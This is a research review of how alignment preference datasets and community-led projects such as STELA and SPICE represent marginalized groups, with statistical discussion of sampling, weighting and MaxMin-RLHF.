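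For many social groups, D3CODE cannot measure the gap between members' judgements and those of their region. It includes hundreds of comments about gender, sexual orientation and religion, but Davani and colleagues did not ask participants about their sexual orientation, which could be dangerous to disclose in some of the countries, and did not analyse caste. At most 41 of the 4,309 participants identified as neither men nor women. The dataset can show that regions judged a comment about gay people differently, but not whether gay participants agreed with their own region's verdict.

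A comment about a minority can seem harmless to most people in a country and still hurt the people it describes. As with PLURAL, a system that matches a country's values can therefore harm that country's marginalized groups. The companion study also warns about this conflict.

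## STELA and SPICE: starting from particular communities

A national survey can miss a group by recruiting too few of its members or not recording who belongs to it. Some researchers avoid this by recruiting from particular communities. In *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind team held focus groups with four communities in the United States and turned their comments into rules for chatbots. In *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (Dev, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a team mostly at Google Research asked students in India to write down stereotypes they knew of and compiled the answers into a dataset called SPICE.

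Neither project collected preferences between responses. But annotators could use STELA's rules to decide what to look for when comparing responses, and researchers can use SPICE to test models for biases they might not have thought of.

### From a remark to a rule

Bergman and colleagues recruited 44 people through an outside company: 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. All of them spoke fluent English. Each community had two video sessions of four to six people between December 2022 and March 2023, and each person received $150 for about two hours' work. The process had four stages:

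1. Four experts on hateful speech, each assigned to one community, listed typical themes, such as the suggestion that Latina/o/x people are in the country illegally. A language model wrote conversations on these themes, playing both the user and the chatbot. The researchers picked 6 to 10 for each session, choosing ones that were neither clearly harmless nor very toxic.
2. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's responses were, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator and rated them again. In each community's first session, they could also say which themes were missing, and the researchers added these to the second session.
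3. Two of the researchers separately turned the participants' complaints and suggestions into draft rules, then merged similar ones. If only one of them had spotted a rule, they kept it.
4. Four experts checked that the rules were clear and faithful to what participants had said.

In one conversation in the Southeast Asian sessions, a user from a rural part of the region asked about scholarships to pay for a PhD. The chatbot first said the user would probably qualify. When the user mentioned five years of work as a software engineer, it replied that they were "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it could not judge this and sent the user to someone who could.

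Bergman and colleagues use this remark to illustrate the wider complaint that chatbots assume too much about their users. From the Southeast Asian sessions, they drafted a rule that a chatbot "should not assume the user's preferences", then merged it with similar drafts from the Latina/o/x and women's sessions. The final rule was that a chatbot "should not assume any qualities about the user", such as identity, preferences or intentions, unless the user has stated them.

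The researchers' wording goes further than their three drafts. None of the drafts mentioned identity or intentions, and the one from the women's sessions objected only to "too many" assumptions. Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot, already had the rule "Do not make assumptions about the user; only draw conclusions supported by the dialogue," so in this case the focus groups gave developers a concrete reason for an existing rule.

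### How the rules differed from developers' rules

The STELA process produced 38 rules. Bergman and colleagues compared them with published rules for three models from 2022 and 2023: Anthropic's Claude (57 rules), Sparrow (23) and Meta's Llama 2 (11). They sorted the rules into ten categories, and a rule could belong to more than one. The table shows the share of each set's category labels that fell into each of seven of these categories.

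| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Honesty | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Human rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Impartiality | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpfulness | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humility | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |

Participants wanted chatbots to give sources, avoid treating one culture as the norm and sound less certain about complicated social questions. Bergman and colleagues suggest that people whose experiences others often dismiss may be especially concerned about these things.

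That may be right, but the study had no comparison group. White men discussing the same conversations might also have asked for sources and neutral answers. The choice of conversations also makes it unsurprising that fewer of the participants' rules were about harm. Developers write rules to cover everything a model might do, including helping someone build a weapon, whereas participants responded to a few ambiguous exchanges about their own communities. The researchers had also left out the most toxic material to protect participants. *CALMA* (2025), which proposes another way to draw values from communities, points out that STELA's rules came from dialogues the researchers had selected, on themes set in advance.

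The differences between the four communities are even less certain. The African American sessions produced five rules about humility and the women's sessions produced two, but one talkative participant could have caused that gap.

The more specific comments are better evidence that the method adds something. Latina/o/x participants objected to the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want a chatbot to infer race from skin colour. In another conversation, a chatbot said that African Americans had less access to computers because of "socio-economic factors". A participant called this partly correct but said it left out that states "don't provide the same services to black schools". A general rule against harmful stereotypes would probably not have caught that omission.

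Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the community rules, and they leave open whether those rules would reduce harm more than developers' rules do.

### Stereotypes that earlier lists missed

To test a model for stereotypes, researchers need a list of them. Earlier teams working on India had paired identities with attributes, using their own word lists or a language model's help, and asked annotators which pairs were real stereotypes. The annotators could reject pairs but not add any. Dev and colleagues instead gave people an empty table and asked each person for 5 to 15 stereotypes in English. Respondents reported stereotypes they knew, whether or not they believed them.

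The team expected social media and crowdwork websites to give them a skewed sample of Indian society, so they recruited at public universities, which reserve places for disadvantaged groups. They distributed 800 surveys in Delhi, Haryana, Orissa, Maharashtra and Andhra Pradesh, half at city universities and half at suburban ones. They received 655 usable responses and paid each person 1,000 rupees for half an hour or less.

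SPICE contains over 2,000 stereotypes and covers about 500 identities missing from the two earlier datasets, which together covered only 27 identities. A rough search of SPICE found at least 327 stereotypes about regions and states, 165 about religion and 121 about caste. For 17 state identities that the earlier datasets included, SPICE added over 140 stereotypes to the 33 already known.

Some stereotypes were local. Two respondents, both at the suburban university in the south, associated the Mangala caste with barbering. Other stereotypes combined traits, such as the one that Muslim women are oppressed. Respondents also reported stereotypes about their own groups. Those from the Scheduled Castes wrote that Dalits are seen as uneducated and untouchable, while those in the General category, which has no caste-based quota, wrote that Brahmins are seen as superior.

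Dev and colleagues scored some of the stereotypes for offensiveness from −1 to 4, using ratings from an earlier study. The average was −0.74 for stereotypes about Brahmins and 2.33 for those about Dalits and Scheduled Castes. It was −0.5 for Hindus and 2.71 for Muslims. But the earlier study had rated only 217 of SPICE's roughly 1,400 attributes. Several caste slurs and insults about dark skin had no score, so the true gaps may be wider.

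The team then tested four older language models. Each model had to decide whether a sentence such as "The Punjabi person bought a cake" implied that "the alcoholic person bought a cake". It does not, so a yes answer reflects a stereotype. When the test included SPICE's regional stereotypes as well as the earlier lists, the share of such errors rose for every model, from 7.5% to 16.0% for XLNet and from 9.1% to 11.5% for BART.

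For caste, the models made this error on 25% to 32% of sentence pairs. That figure is harder to interpret because some pairs are partly about word meanings. "Baniya", for example, is both a caste and a word for a trader. The team also did not report how often the models made the same error with attributes picked at random.

SPICE asked about caste directly, unlike Community Alignment, which sorted Indians by language family. But only 6% of respondents (about 39 people) said they belonged to the Scheduled Castes and 4% (about 26) to the Scheduled Tribes, less than half of each group's share of the population. Another 55% were in the General category. Of all respondents, 92.5% were aged 18 to 24. Nobody took the survey in the North East, so the stereotype that North Easterners are "Chinese" or "not Indian" came from people in other regions.

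Dev and colleagues acknowledge that few Indians use English and that those who do are often privileged. They suggest workshops in local languages to reach other communities.

### Later work on caste and Indigenous communities

More recent tests cover caste in greater detail, but often rely on very few people to check it. *FairI Tales* (2025) found that language models were biased against Dalits, Chamars (a Dalit caste) and tribal groups, and in favour of Brahmins. For the dataset *IndRegBias* (2026), six university students labelled Indian social media comments for regional bias, including caste stereotypes tied to a region.

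*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests whether models react to indirect clues about a person's identity. A hundred annotators from around the world checked the clues for traits such as race and gender, but only ten people in India checked those for caste. The team selected these ten by country, which doesn't ensure that any belonged to a caste that faces discrimination. If members of the Scheduled Castes made up 6% of the available annotators, as they did of SPICE's respondents, a random sample of ten would have a 54% chance of including none.

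Recording each annotator's caste would help, but Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, argue that caste must also be studied as a relationship. Some households, for example, employ lower-caste helpers but keep them out of the kitchen. The researchers therefore asked Google's Gemini for pictures of both individuals and pairs of people doing ordinary things such as eating, praying or studying. They used 16 names, some typical of upper or lower castes and others ambiguous or without a surname. They concluded from the 1,536 images that the model imposed a caste hierarchy even without an explicit marker of caste.

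They studied images, not preferences, and their conclusion depends partly on how they interpreted the pictures. But it suggests a gap in preference data too. An annotator who judges a response about one Dalit character may find nothing wrong with it, even if the same model would have the Dalit serve the Brahmin in a story about the two at dinner. *Sima AIunty* (2026) similarly tests how language models compare people of different castes as marriage partners.

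Other projects give communities more control over the test. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), Indian civil society groups and users helped decide which questions to ask health chatbots and how to score the answers. *AI for Abolition?* (2025), which is closer to preference data, drew values from interviews and focus groups and checked them with the participants. The plan is for annotators to use these values as a "constitution" when they choose between pairs of responses.

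*Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) deals with speech recordings rather than preferences, but other researchers could borrow a method it describes, called "yarning". People talk in a group instead of answering a researcher one to one, which makes them less self-conscious. Earlier research led by Collard, an Indigenous researcher, extended this approach to the choice of participants, places and methods. People used to yarning may say less on a website that shows one person four responses at a time.

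### Harding's case for strong objectivity

The philosopher of science Sandra Harding argued that research becomes more objective when it starts from marginalized lives. Her theory gives a reason to start with particular communities even when a national sample already includes some of their members, though neither the STELA nor the SPICE team presents its work as applying it.

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), Harding notes that science normally removes bias by having different researchers repeat an experiment. This tends to reveal values on which the researchers disagree, but not values they all share. If a profession excludes women and African Americans, its members may never notice the sexist or racist assumptions in their work, however carefully they repeat it. The usual rules of method also start too late, because they cover how to test a hypothesis but not how researchers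 choose a problem or define its terms.

This could happen with preference data. Suppose a chatbot that writes letters to landlords always puts the tenant's full name in the first line. Annotators who have never lost a flat because of their surname would see no problem and agree with each other almost perfectly. In India, where a surname can reveal caste, a Dalit tenant might ask why the landlord needs it before a viewing. Anyone can investigate that question, but people who have never faced discrimination over their surname are much less likely to think of it.

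The tenant's experience does not settle whether surnames affect replies. To find out, researchers would have to study landlords, perhaps by sending them identical letters under different names. Harding draws the same distinction when she writes that marginalized lives provide "the scientific problems and the research agendas—not the solutions", which may lie in what powerful people believe and do.

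She also rejects the idea that only oppressed people can produce this knowledge. Hegel was not a slave, she points out, but he argued that the relationship between master and slave was easier to understand from the slave's side. She does not think that every group's claims are true for that group either. Women's lives differ by class, race and religion and often conflict, so research that starts from them can produce contradictory accounts. In her view, starting from marginalized lives is necessary for the greatest objectivity but does not guarantee it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* similarly says only that such social positions "can become" productive starting points.

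Harding adds that researchers must examine themselves as critically as they examine their subjects, which she calls "strong reflexivity". For AI developers, that would include asking where their criteria come from. *Desired behaviors*, a study of ethics in machine learning, quotes Anthropic researchers who chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" partly because these criteria seem to capture most of "what we want from an aligned AI", and calls this circular. Asking more annotators to apply the three criteria would not show whether they were the right ones.

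STELA only partly meets Harding's standard. Participants could suggest missing themes, but the researchers had already decided to study toxic speech, partly because it was a priority in product policy and safety research. Someone who cared more about losing a job to AI had little chance to make that a topic of the study.

One reply to Harding is that ordinary objectivity is enough if researchers apply it to their choice of questions as well as to their tests. She objects that this still suggests research can escape its place in history. The two positions lead to much the same practice in collecting preference data, since under either one developers would look for people who can spot assumptions that the current annotators share. In *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, Harding later defended her approach against newer accounts of objectivity.

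It is unclear how often marginalized people's experiences lead to better questions. Harding's main evidence is that feminist researchers found sexist bias in biology and social science that supposedly neutral research had missed. These successes do not show how often the approach fails. SPICE cannot answer the question either, because most of its respondents were not from the Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, so its gains may come mainly from letting Indians answer freely. But SPICE lists how many people from each caste category reported each stereotype, so researchers could check whether Scheduled Caste respondents were more likely than others to report stereotypes that were missing from earlier lists and that General category respondents did not report.

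### Can a few people represent a community?

Forty-four people are too few to measure opinion, but finding a problem takes fewer people than measuring how common it is. If 20% of a community has noticed a problem, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 12 randomly chosen members, the size of STELA's largest groups, has noticed it. If only 5% has noticed it, the chance is 46%. The chance that someone mentions the problem is lower, since people do not say everything they know in 90 minutes. A small study should therefore pick up common problems but could easily miss rarer ones. Some claims need only one person to raise them. For example, researchers could check the remark about black schools against public records without asking how many African Americans agree.

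A small study also gives each participant a lot of influence. The outside company recruited STELA's participants to vary in age, income and area of residence, so they were not community leaders or self-appointed spokespeople. But they had all signed up for paid research, spoke fluent English and could join a video call. The experts who supplied the themes, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, are closer to spokespeople, as are the experts who reviewed the rules. Returning the draft rules to participants, as *AI for Abolition?* did with its values, would have given ordinary members the final say on what they had meant.

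Members of a community also disagree with one another. "Southeast Asian" covers people from many countries, and women are half the population. STELA's participants did not have to reach a consensus, but a merged rule does not show how many of them supported it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studies reclaimed language, words that began as slurs and that some of their targets now use for themselves. It finds that attitudes to these words vary within communities and that automated moderation fails to capture this variation. A single rule for a whole community would also fail to capture it.

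Developers can record disagreement instead of hiding it. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators discussed how they had interpreted hate speech, which helped the researchers understand why the annotators' labels differed. Neither these discussions nor Harding's theory, which predicts the disagreement, settles which side a developer should follow.

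Taking part can be unpleasant and time-consuming. STELA asked people to read veiled insults about their own communities, and SPICE's respondents wrote some down. Both teams paid participants, and Bergman and colleagues used content warnings, made the preparatory questions optional and let people leave at any time. Bergman and colleagues also acknowledge that participatory research can exploit communities if the developer gets most of the benefit. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) argues that communities should have authority over their data, including the power to refuse some uses, rather than provide free labour for AI companies.

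Researchers can take on more of the work. Harding says that members of dominant groups should learn about marginalized people's histories and hopes before collaborating with them. *MonitrLLM* (2026) reduces the work asked of participants with a browser extension that records their ordinary conversations with a chatbot and lets them add what they were trying to do and whether it worked. They don't have to attend a session or invent test questions, but full transcripts can reveal far more about a person than a survey answer.

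None of these methods can measure what share of a community holds a view. The 21.3% for impartiality in STELA is a share of category labels (10 of 47), not of participants, and still less of women or African Americans. SPICE's counts are not population estimates either, because they come from students at selected universities. Dev and colleagues warn that a stereotype's absence from the list does not mean it is absent from Indian society. Harding would object to treating representativeness as the main test. When a physicist asked whether democratic science meant putting randomly chosen people from each state in charge of national projects, she took the question as a sign that even educated Americans rarely associate democracy with "genuine community dialogue". But a developer cannot learn from dialogue how many people a rule would help or harm. Estimating that still requires a sample that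 includes enough of those people.

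## Do national samples reach marginalized groups?

The seven efforts differ on all five of the choices that decide who is heard:

| Project | Countries | Sampling frame | Language and device | Traits matched | How answers are combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Those in the World Values Survey and Pew surveys | National probability samples | National languages, mostly with an interviewer | Mainly random selection, not quotas | Share of each country choosing each option |
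| PLURAL | 20 | People who had answered two large values surveys | Survey in national languages, training text in English | Sex, age, education | One trained model per country |
| PRISM | About 75 countries of birth | Prolific | Fluent English, laptop or desktop | Age, ethnicity and gender in the US and UK, usually gender elsewhere | Average ratings, or contests between models |
| Community Alignment | 5 | YouGov (survey), hired annotators (dataset) | Five languages, but annotators needed some English | Survey: age, gender, education, region. Dataset subsets: age, gender, ethnicity | Individual choices, which others pool by country |
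| Global Dialogues | 50 to 70 per round | Prolific | Seven languages, online | Region, plus sex and country where numbers allow | Share who agree with each answer |
| D3CODE and DICES | 21 (D3CODE), India and the US (DICES) | Online survey pool, recruited raters | English | Age and gender, country and gender, or race, age and gender | Averages and majority votes by group |
| STELA and SPICE | US (STELA), India (SPICE) | A recruitment company, public universities | English | None by national quota | Merged rules, a list of stereotypes with counts |

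None of the projects that set quotas had one for religion, caste, disability or sexuality. Random selection includes members of small groups without a quota, but the published data may not show who they are. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses a processed version of GlobalOpinionQA with 2,088 questions and 28,763 country-question pairs, or about 14 countries per question. Each pair has one set of percentages for the whole country, so anyone who wants a minority's answers has to go back to the original surveys.

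Whether adding countries would help depends on why a group is missing. Some groups are a minority in one country and a majority in another. Others, such as disabled people, are a minority everywhere. And some people are outside the sampling frame wherever they live.

### Minorities in one country, majorities in another

A dataset with few Muslims can gain thousands by adding a sample from Indonesia. This helps with questions about Islam itself, such as whether advice on fasting is accurate and respectful. But suppose a Muslim woman in France asks a chatbot whether to wear her headscarf to a job interview. Most Indonesians share her religion, but they have never applied for a job as members of a religious minority, so their preferences are weak evidence about what would help her.

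Models do seem to match European Muslims' opinions poorly. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 people in 30 countries. The people had answered 47 questions about values and opinions in the European Social Survey, a long-running survey that also covers Israel. For each question, the match between a person and a model was

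$$A = 1-\frac{|a_p-a_m|}{R}$$

where $a_p$ is the person's answer, $a_m$ is the model's most common answer over 20 attempts, and $R$ is the number of options. The researchers averaged this over the questions that every model answered. Muslims were further below the overall average than any other social group, by 0.035. If every question had five options, this would be like standing one step further from the model on about one question in six. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority were 0.01 below average.

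Some of the questions were about gay rights and gender equality, on which most models support equal rights or refuse to answer. That could explain much of the gap. The figure also pools Muslims from all 30 countries, so it mixes the effect of religion with the effect of where European Muslims live.

Wightman and colleagues cite Akaliyski and colleagues (2021), who argue that nations shape values more than religions that span many countries do. If so, Indonesian Muslims are an even poorer substitute for French Muslims. Other researchers disagree about how strongly nations shape values, as the variance shares from D3CODE and similar studies showed.

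A shared language or ancestry has the same limits. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) studied nine communities that live on both sides of China's south-western border. One is the Dai, who are related to the Thai majority of Thailand. Adding Thailand to a dataset would bring in people who run their own state, while the Dai are one of China's official minorities. Another is the Jingpo, known in Myanmar as the Kachin, who are a minority in both countries. The World Values Survey left out Kachin State when it surveyed Myanmar in 2020, so adding Myanmar would have missed the people there too.

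National categories also make it hard to count a community that spans a border as one group. China began sorting its population into what are now 56 official categories in the 1950s. A neighbouring state may use another name for the same people, or may not recognise them as a group. Sun and colleagues found that models often describe these communities as belonging to a single nation. They counted this in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's answers in English and 62.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers in Chinese, often when the same model had correctly answered a yes/no question about the community's ties across the border. They tested models' answers, not people's preferences, but a dataset organised by country relies on the same assumption that each person belongs to one national culture.

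### Minorities in every country

The World Health Organization estimates that about 16% of the world's people have a significant disability. Disabled people are a minority in every country, so adding countries does not raise their share of the sample.

Sampling many countries can provide enough respondents to study narrower groups, such as blind people or wheelchair users. If a group makes up 2% of every country, one sample of 1,000 has about 20 members, and 20 such samples have about 400. That is enough to estimate the group's views worldwide to within about 5 percentage points. But every country has to record the trait in the same way. The members also need enough in common for a joint estimate to be useful, and a blind person in Sweden may want very different things from a chatbot than one in Zimbabwe.

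Neither PRISM nor Community Alignment lists disability among the traits it recorded. *Demographic Pluralism* also uses VITAL, a set of 1,676 country–question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA on health and the environment. VITAL compares countries, so it cannot show whether disabled people answer differently from everyone else, even on questions about healthcare.

The task itself may exclude some people. PRISM's participants rated responses by moving a slider that showed no number, which could be hard to do with a screen reader. A project that uses the same task in 50 countries may exclude the same groups in each one.

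Even large surveys can include too few members of some groups to analyze. The European Social Survey let people give their gender as "other", but Wightman and colleagues left this category out because so few of the 50,116 respondents chose it.

### People outside the frame

Recruiting through the same website in more countries still reaches only people who use that website. Household surveys such as the European Social Survey reach people who are offline, but not those who live on the street or in institutions.

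In the European data, models matched the opinions of people who spent little or no time on the internet better than average. Wightman and colleagues do not explain this result, and it describes only Europeans whom a survey could reach at home. Offline people in Zimbabwe, or homeless people in Paris, could be quite different.

Some people are affected by a model they never use. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a patient whose doctor uses a language model to take clinical notes. They say there is no formula for deciding which of these people to prioritise, but suggest considering who has little say in the design and who is most likely to be harmed. Community Alignment's targets for age, gender and education reflected people who use generative AI, so a sample could meet every target and still leave out such patients.

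### How many members a sample includes

Suppose a group makes up 2% of a country. The table shows how many of its members a proportional sample would include, and the margin of error for a question on which the group is evenly split.

| Sample size | Comparable project | Expected members | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | PRISM's target in the US and the UK | 6 | 40 points |
| 1,200 | World Values Survey's usual target | 24 | 20 points |
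| 3,000 | Community Alignment's survey, per country | 60 | 13 points |
| 19,250 | None of the seven | 385 | 5 points |

These margins come from the formula used for Global Dialogues, with $n$ now the number of group members in the sample. The formula is only a rough guide for six people, but the uncertainty is clearly large. If three of the six prefer a response, support in the whole group could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. A random sample of 300 may also include fewer than six members, with about a 15% chance of including three or fewer.

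A survey that includes 60 members of a group can detect large differences between the group and the country, such as when 95% of the group prefers a response that 40% of the country prefers. It will not reliably detect a difference of 10 points, and 60 people are too few to compare women with men or young with old inside the group.

### When the majority decides

A larger sample measures a minority's views more precisely, but it does not give the minority more votes. Take a country where 90% of people belong to a majority that prefers response A to response B by 60 to 40. The other 10% belong to a minority that prefers B by 95 to 5. Support for A is

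$$0.9\times 60\% + 0.1\times 5\% = 54.5\%$$

so A wins. Now add ten more countries with the same make-up. Support for A is 54.5% in each of them and 54.5% overall. The dataset includes eleven times as many minority members, and A still wins everywhere. Training can widen that narrow lead. Under the idealized formula for DPO, with PLURAL's setting of $\beta=0.1$ and a model that starts out giving A and B equally often, the trained model would give A about 86% of the time.

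A different mix of countries could change the result. Suppose that in two of the eleven countries, the group that is a minority in the first country makes up 90% of the population and still prefers B by 95 to 5. If every country counts equally, support for A falls to 46.5% and B wins. The minority in the first country then gets the response it prefers because of people in other countries.

But adding countries where the group is the majority helps only if its preference comes from something it shares across borders, such as a religious teaching. If the preference comes from being outnumbered, the group may prefer A by 60 to 40 in those countries, and the local minority may prefer B by 95 to 5. Support for A is then 54.5% there too, so adding those countries doesn't change the overall result.

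### Arguments for and against national samples

The main argument for national samples is that people don't have to be important, organised or articulate to take part. In a well-run probability sample, a farm worker's answer counts as much as a minister's once the researchers have weighted for unequal chances of selection. Others can check the result against a census or repeat the survey. The researchers also don't pick spokespeople, whereas the results of a focus group depend heavily on whom the organisers invite.

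Differences between countries are also large. In the European data, the average match with models was 0.09 higher in Sweden than in Bulgaria, a wider gap than between any two groups defined by a single social trait. To check whether this was because countries have different mixes of people, Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country to have roughly the same mix of age, education, religion and other traits. The differences between countries hardly shrank. A project that recruited a wide range of social groups in one country would therefore miss a good deal that other countries could add.

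The result depends on which questions are asked, though. On the full set, country alone predicted how closely a person matched a model at least as well as 15 social traits combined. On 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as how much someone identifies with a described person, country was a much weaker predictor for most of the models.

Critics can answer each of the arguments for equality, checking and independence. People count equally only within a country. Wightman and colleagues deliberately did not weight countries by population, so that large countries would not dominate the results, and a person in a small country therefore counted for more than one in a large country. Samples can be checked only on traits with reliable population figures. Independence is limited too, because someone still chooses the categories even though nobody chooses spokespeople.

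Categories that suit the majority can hide a minority completely, as when Community Alignment's labels for India put Dalits and Brahmins in the same group. Wightman and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own study, citing Dervin (1989), who described research categories as inventions that can serve their inventors and worsen inequality. To evaluate PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues asked people what was typical of their country because an individual's values may deviate from "the cultural center". This makes sense for measuring a national average, but it treats a minority's values as a departure from the country's culture rather than part of it.

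Defenders can reply that researchers are free to change the categories, and that PRISM let people describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words. This helps with analysis but not much with recruitment, because no census reports how many people would choose each description.

The other major objection is that averages hide losses for particular groups. In PRISM's welfare experiment, panels of white Americans seemed to choose better models for the sample as a whole but worse ones for non-white people. Country averages also hide class differences. In the European data, people comfortable on their household income matched models 0.0385 better than those who found it hardest to manage.

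Both gaps arguably come from averaging people's answers rather than from sampling, since researchers found them in survey-style data that kept each person's answers and traits. But they could find them only because the groups were large and the traits were recorded. PRISM's American sample is large enough to compare white and non-white people, but far too small to analyze Native Americans separately.

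### Oversampling with weights

Oversampling means recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population would give. In a proportional sample of 3,000 people, a group that makes up 2% of the population would have 60 members. If the survey instead recruited 300 people from the group and 2,700 from everyone else, the margin of error for the group would fall from 13 points to less than 6.

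To get an accurate national total, the researchers then count each group member as 0.2 of a person and everyone else as about 1.09. Weighting usually makes a sample less precise, but the loss here is small. The 3,000 people give national estimates about as precise as those from an unweighted sample of 2,800, according to the design-effect formula that Hadfield applied to Global Dialogues.

Finding the 300 is the expensive part. Without a list of members, researchers would have to contact about 15,000 people at random and ask each of them about the trait. They can save money by searching where many members live, but members who live elsewhere may have different views. Online panels let researchers screen people cheaply, but only those who have already joined.

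Oversampling also doesn't change the vote, because weighting returns A's share to 54.5%. But it does let the developer know with some confidence that 95% of the minority wanted B.

### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Researchers can also estimate a small group's views by borrowing information from similar people. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement between annotators, recommends recording their traits partly so that researchers can correct a sample with poststratification. This means splitting the population into cells, such as women under 40 in the north, and weighting each cell by its true size:

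$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_c N_c\,\hat\theta_c}{\sum_c N_c}$$

Here $\hat\theta_c$ is the estimated support for a response in cell $c$, and $N_c$ is the number of people in the population who belong to that cell.

Many cells will have one person in the sample or none. Multilevel regression fills the gaps with a statistical model that predicts each cell's answer from its traits. It relies on a cell's own data where there is plenty, and otherwise pulls the estimate towards the pattern in the rest of the sample. In a simple version, the estimate for a group with $n$ members is

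$$\hat\theta_g=\frac{n}{n+k}\,\bar y_g+\frac{k}{n+k}\,\bar y$$

where $\bar y_g$ is the group's average in the sample, $\bar y$ is the average of everyone else, and $k$ is larger when groups usually differ less. If groups typically differ by about 10 percentage points, $k$ is about 25.

This pull makes estimates steadier for ordinary groups, but it can hide an unusual group's preferences. In the earlier example, the minority prefers B by 95 to 5. If the sample includes six of its members, none of whom choose A, and the other people in the sample choose A 60% of the time, the formula estimates the minority's support for A at 48%, when the true figure is 5%. With 60 members, three of whom choose A, the estimate is 21%. The method is least accurate for distinctive groups that are rare in the sample, unless the researchers have other information about them.

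It also requires population counts for each cell. France's census cannot provide these for religion, and few countries have good figures on sexuality. Like any weighting, it cannot make up for the absence of people unlike anyone in the sample, such as the offline villagers missing from Global Dialogues.

### Reporting results by group

Publishing separate results for each group takes little extra work once the data exists, and it can reveal a loss that an average hides. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* goes further and recommends releasing each annotator's preferences without combining them, so that other researchers can study why people disagree.

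A group's average can hide variation within the group. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) argues that a model represents a group only if it also reproduces how much members differ and how their answers to different questions are correlated. For example, half of a group might want a chatbot to mention religion, and half might want it to advise consulting the family. These could be the same people, in which case a response that does both suits half the group completely, or different people, in which case nobody wants both. Each question, reported separately, would show 50% either way.

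Searching many groups for differences also produces false positives. With 20 groups and 60 questions there are 1,200 comparisons, and if no real differences existed, about 60 would still pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance. Researchers can reduce the problem by specifying in advance which comparisons they will test, or by checking surprising results in a new sample. Both methods work only for groups that the survey records.

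### Protecting the worst-off group

Unlike the remedies so far, which improve what developers know, changing the training objective affects whose preferences the model favors. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) note in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model learns an average of all groups' preferences, weighted by their share of the data. They prove that, under their assumptions, the resulting model must fall short of what a group wants by a minimum amount that grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data gets smaller.

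They demonstrated this by using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. They trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the groups and checked how often it predicted each group's choices. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the accuracy on a test set with the same mixture as the training data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy on the same mixture |
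|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. But a developer who tested it on a proportional sample would see about the same accuracy as for the evenly mixed data, and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

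MaxMin-RLHF replaces the single reward model with one for each group. It finds the groups by sorting annotators according to which reward model best predicts their choices, updating the reward models, and repeating until the sorting settles down. It then trains the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;F_u(\pi)-\beta D(\pi,\pi_0)$$

$F_u(\pi)$ is the average score that group $u$'s reward model gives to the language model's responses, and $D$ is a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. At each step, training improves responses for the group with the lowest score.

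In the example with responses A and B, always giving A suits 60% of the majority and 5% of the minority. Giving each response half the time suits 50% of each group, the highest share that any mixture can achieve for the worse-off group. The share of the whole population that gets its preferred response drops from 54.5% to 50%.

On one pair of groups, GPT-4 preferred the responses of a model trained with the new method to the original model's 57.5% of the time when judging for one group and 60% when judging for the other. With a single reward model and a 10 to 1 mixture, the figures were 55% and 45%. The pattern was similar on two other pairs, so protecting the minority did not seem to make the responses worse for the majority. But the tests used 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the responses.

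The method may also struggle with real marginalized groups. Chakraborty and colleagues fixed the number of groups at two, and the sorting worked on data where the two were equal in size. If the method looked for two groups among thousands of real annotators, it might separate people who like long responses from people who like short ones, and split a 2% religious minority between them.

The groups' scores are also hard to compare. The reward formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score from one group's reward model would not change any predictions, but it could change which group appears worst off. Developers have to put the scores on a common scale, and they cannot determine that scale from the preferences alone.

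There is also a moral objection to the rule, which ignores group size. In the example, the half-and-half mixture would be best under the rule even if the minority were one person in a thousand. The rule would also protect people whose main complaint is that a model will not insult others. Survey results can't determine which groups deserve this protection, so someone has to decide.

### Community-led work paired with surveys

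Focus groups and surveys have different weaknesses, so a project can use them together. It could begin by asking members of a community what goes wrong when they use a chatbot, which is where Harding's strong objectivity would start. Members could also write some of the responses that people later choose between, since Zhang and colleagues found that the range is narrow when models write them all. A survey that oversamples the community would then measure how many members share the complaints and how a change would affect everyone else. Finally, the community could review the researchers' interpretation of the results.

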